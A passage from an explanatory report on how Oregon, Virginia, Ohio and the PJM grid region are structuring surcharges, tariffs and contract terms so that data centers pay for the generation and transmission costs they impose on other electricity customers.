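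The commission also added a surcharge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for data centers with 100 MW or more of capacity. A 100 MW site that draws 80 MW on average would pay about $7 million a year. The money goes to energy efficiency, home repairs and local energy projects for households that struggle with their bills.

Environmental groups and a tribal fisheries commission supported a surcharge to offset some of the effects of data centers' growth and help low-income households with their bills. The utility commission's reason for the surcharge was that very large data centers use scarce clean power and transmission, which can raise costs for the whole region. The Data Center Coalition, Amazon and PGE opposed the surcharge. The coalition argued that state law already sets a charge for such public purposes and forbids the utility commission from creating a different one. The utility commission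 replied that the new charge has a different structure and purpose.

The companies reasonably object that the commission set a specific charge for a cost it called "difficult to quantify," but a charge of zero would also have been a guess, and probably a worse one. The commission's best defense is the evidence from PJM, where data centers raised prices in a way that ordinary rates do not capture.

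In a 2025 report from Harvard Law School, Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe argued that utilities use confidential contracts to give technology companies discounts that other customers pay for and cannot check. Beer and colleagues respond that regulators usually review such contracts even when the public cannot see them. That review can protect other customers, but only if the regulator has enough staff and information to challenge the utility.

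Charging other customers for data centers' transmission connections is harder to justify. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 local transmission projects that utilities planned in seven PJM states in 2024 to connect data centers, at a cost of $4.36 billion. The utilities described only six as having no cost to other customers. Some data centers may have paid part of the cost through separate agreements, so the total may overstate what other customers pay. Even Beer and colleagues, whose study the industry funded, call the handling of these costs a serious problem of transparency and incentives.

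The Data Center Coalition asked the commission to reconsider its PGE order, and the commission rejected part of the request. In *Agreement Reached on Pacific Power Data Center Protections*, posted in September, Oregon CUB predicts that the coalition will take the case to the state court of appeals.

### Pacific Power and the utilities outside the law

The Oregon Public Utility Commission approved a framework for Pacific Power, another investor-owned utility, on November 16, 2026 (*PUC Approves Framework To Protect Customers From Future Data Center Costs*, 2026). The framework follows an agreement among the company, the commission's staff, CUB and environmental groups. It requires new data centers to pay for all the generation and local lines needed to serve them.

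For shared transmission, the framework charges customers based on their use instead of their growth. A 50 MW data center on a 100 MW line would pay half the cost. Data centers over 100 MW also pay a small surcharge, and new data centers must be able to reduce their use when the grid is short of power.

The rules apply only to new data centers, so existing customers will not see a rate cut. Oregon CUB considers new data centers the right priority because Pacific Power has very few data centers now and many waiting to connect.

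The POWER Act does not appear to cover the consumer-owned utilities that serve much of Oregon's hyperscale load. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Oregon PUC Approves New Rate Structure to Protect Customers* describes the law as protecting customers of investor-owned utilities. In slides for the governor's advisory committee, Moser and Stevens list two investor-owned utilities where the commission is applying it, PGE and Pacific Power, and possibly a third, Idaho Power.

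All the operating hyperscale data centers in the ECOnorthwest study are outside PGE's territory, and some of Amazon's buy power from the Umatilla Electric Cooperative. The 29 percent rate increase therefore applies to the smaller group of data centers around Portland, not to the facilities that account for Grist's 18.6 percent.

Customers of a cooperative or public utility district have other protections. They elect the board that sets their rates, and the utility has no shareholders who profit from building more. The Bonneville Power Administration's rules for large new loads also keep data centers from using up the region's cheapest electricity. In the Amazon-funded study, Amazon's payments at Umatilla at least covered the added cost of serving the company.

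These protections do not stop data centers from raising the price of power across the region. If a cooperative buys power on the market to serve a new campus, PGE may have to pay more for the power it buys for homes in Portland, and the POWER Act gives the commission no way to charge the campus for the increase.

### Large-load tariffs in Virginia and Ohio

Large-load tariffs, which set rates and contract terms for very large customers, have spread quickly. Beer and colleagues count at least 38 new tariffs between 2018 and 2026, 30 of them from the last two years. Virginia's State Corporation Commission approved a new rate class for Dominion's largest customers in November 2025, to start in January 2027. Ohio's utility commission approved a data center tariff for AEP Ohio in July 2025.

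| Utility | Applies from | Minimum payment | Contract length |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGE, Oregon | 20 MW | 90% of contracted transmission and generation capacity | At least 10 years |
| Dominion, Virginia | 25 MW | 85% of contracted transmission and distribution demand, 60% of generation | 14 years |
| AEP Ohio | 25 MW | 85% of contracted demand | Up to 12 years |

The minimum payments deal with the risk that a utility builds equipment for a data center that then uses little power or closes. A company that contracts for 200 MW and never needs more than 50 MW still pays for most of the equipment. The terms also discourage developers from reserving power at sites where they may never build.

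Long contracts do not remove the risk entirely. Power plants and lines can last 40 or 50 years, so even a 14-year contract leaves decades of costs that other customers might have to cover. A long commitment is also risky for data center companies, which may need less power if computers become more efficient. Most of these tariffs are too new to have gone through a downturn in the industry.

Retail tariffs also do little to limit PJM's capacity prices. A data center in Ohio can pay the full cost of the power lines that serve it and still raise the price of capacity for a household in New Jersey. In January 2026, the region's governors and the White House urged PJM to charge the cost of new power plants to data centers that had neither secured their own supply nor agreed to cut their use during shortages.

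PJM responded in April with a plan to buy about 15 GW of new capacity in a one-time purchase. Data centers and power companies would first have until March 2027 to sign contracts with each other, and PJM would then buy the rest in a separate auction, with contracts of up to 15 years. The effect on households depends on how utilities pass on the cost of those contracts. If they charge it to the data centers that need the power, the purchase could ease the shortage without adding to other customers' bills.
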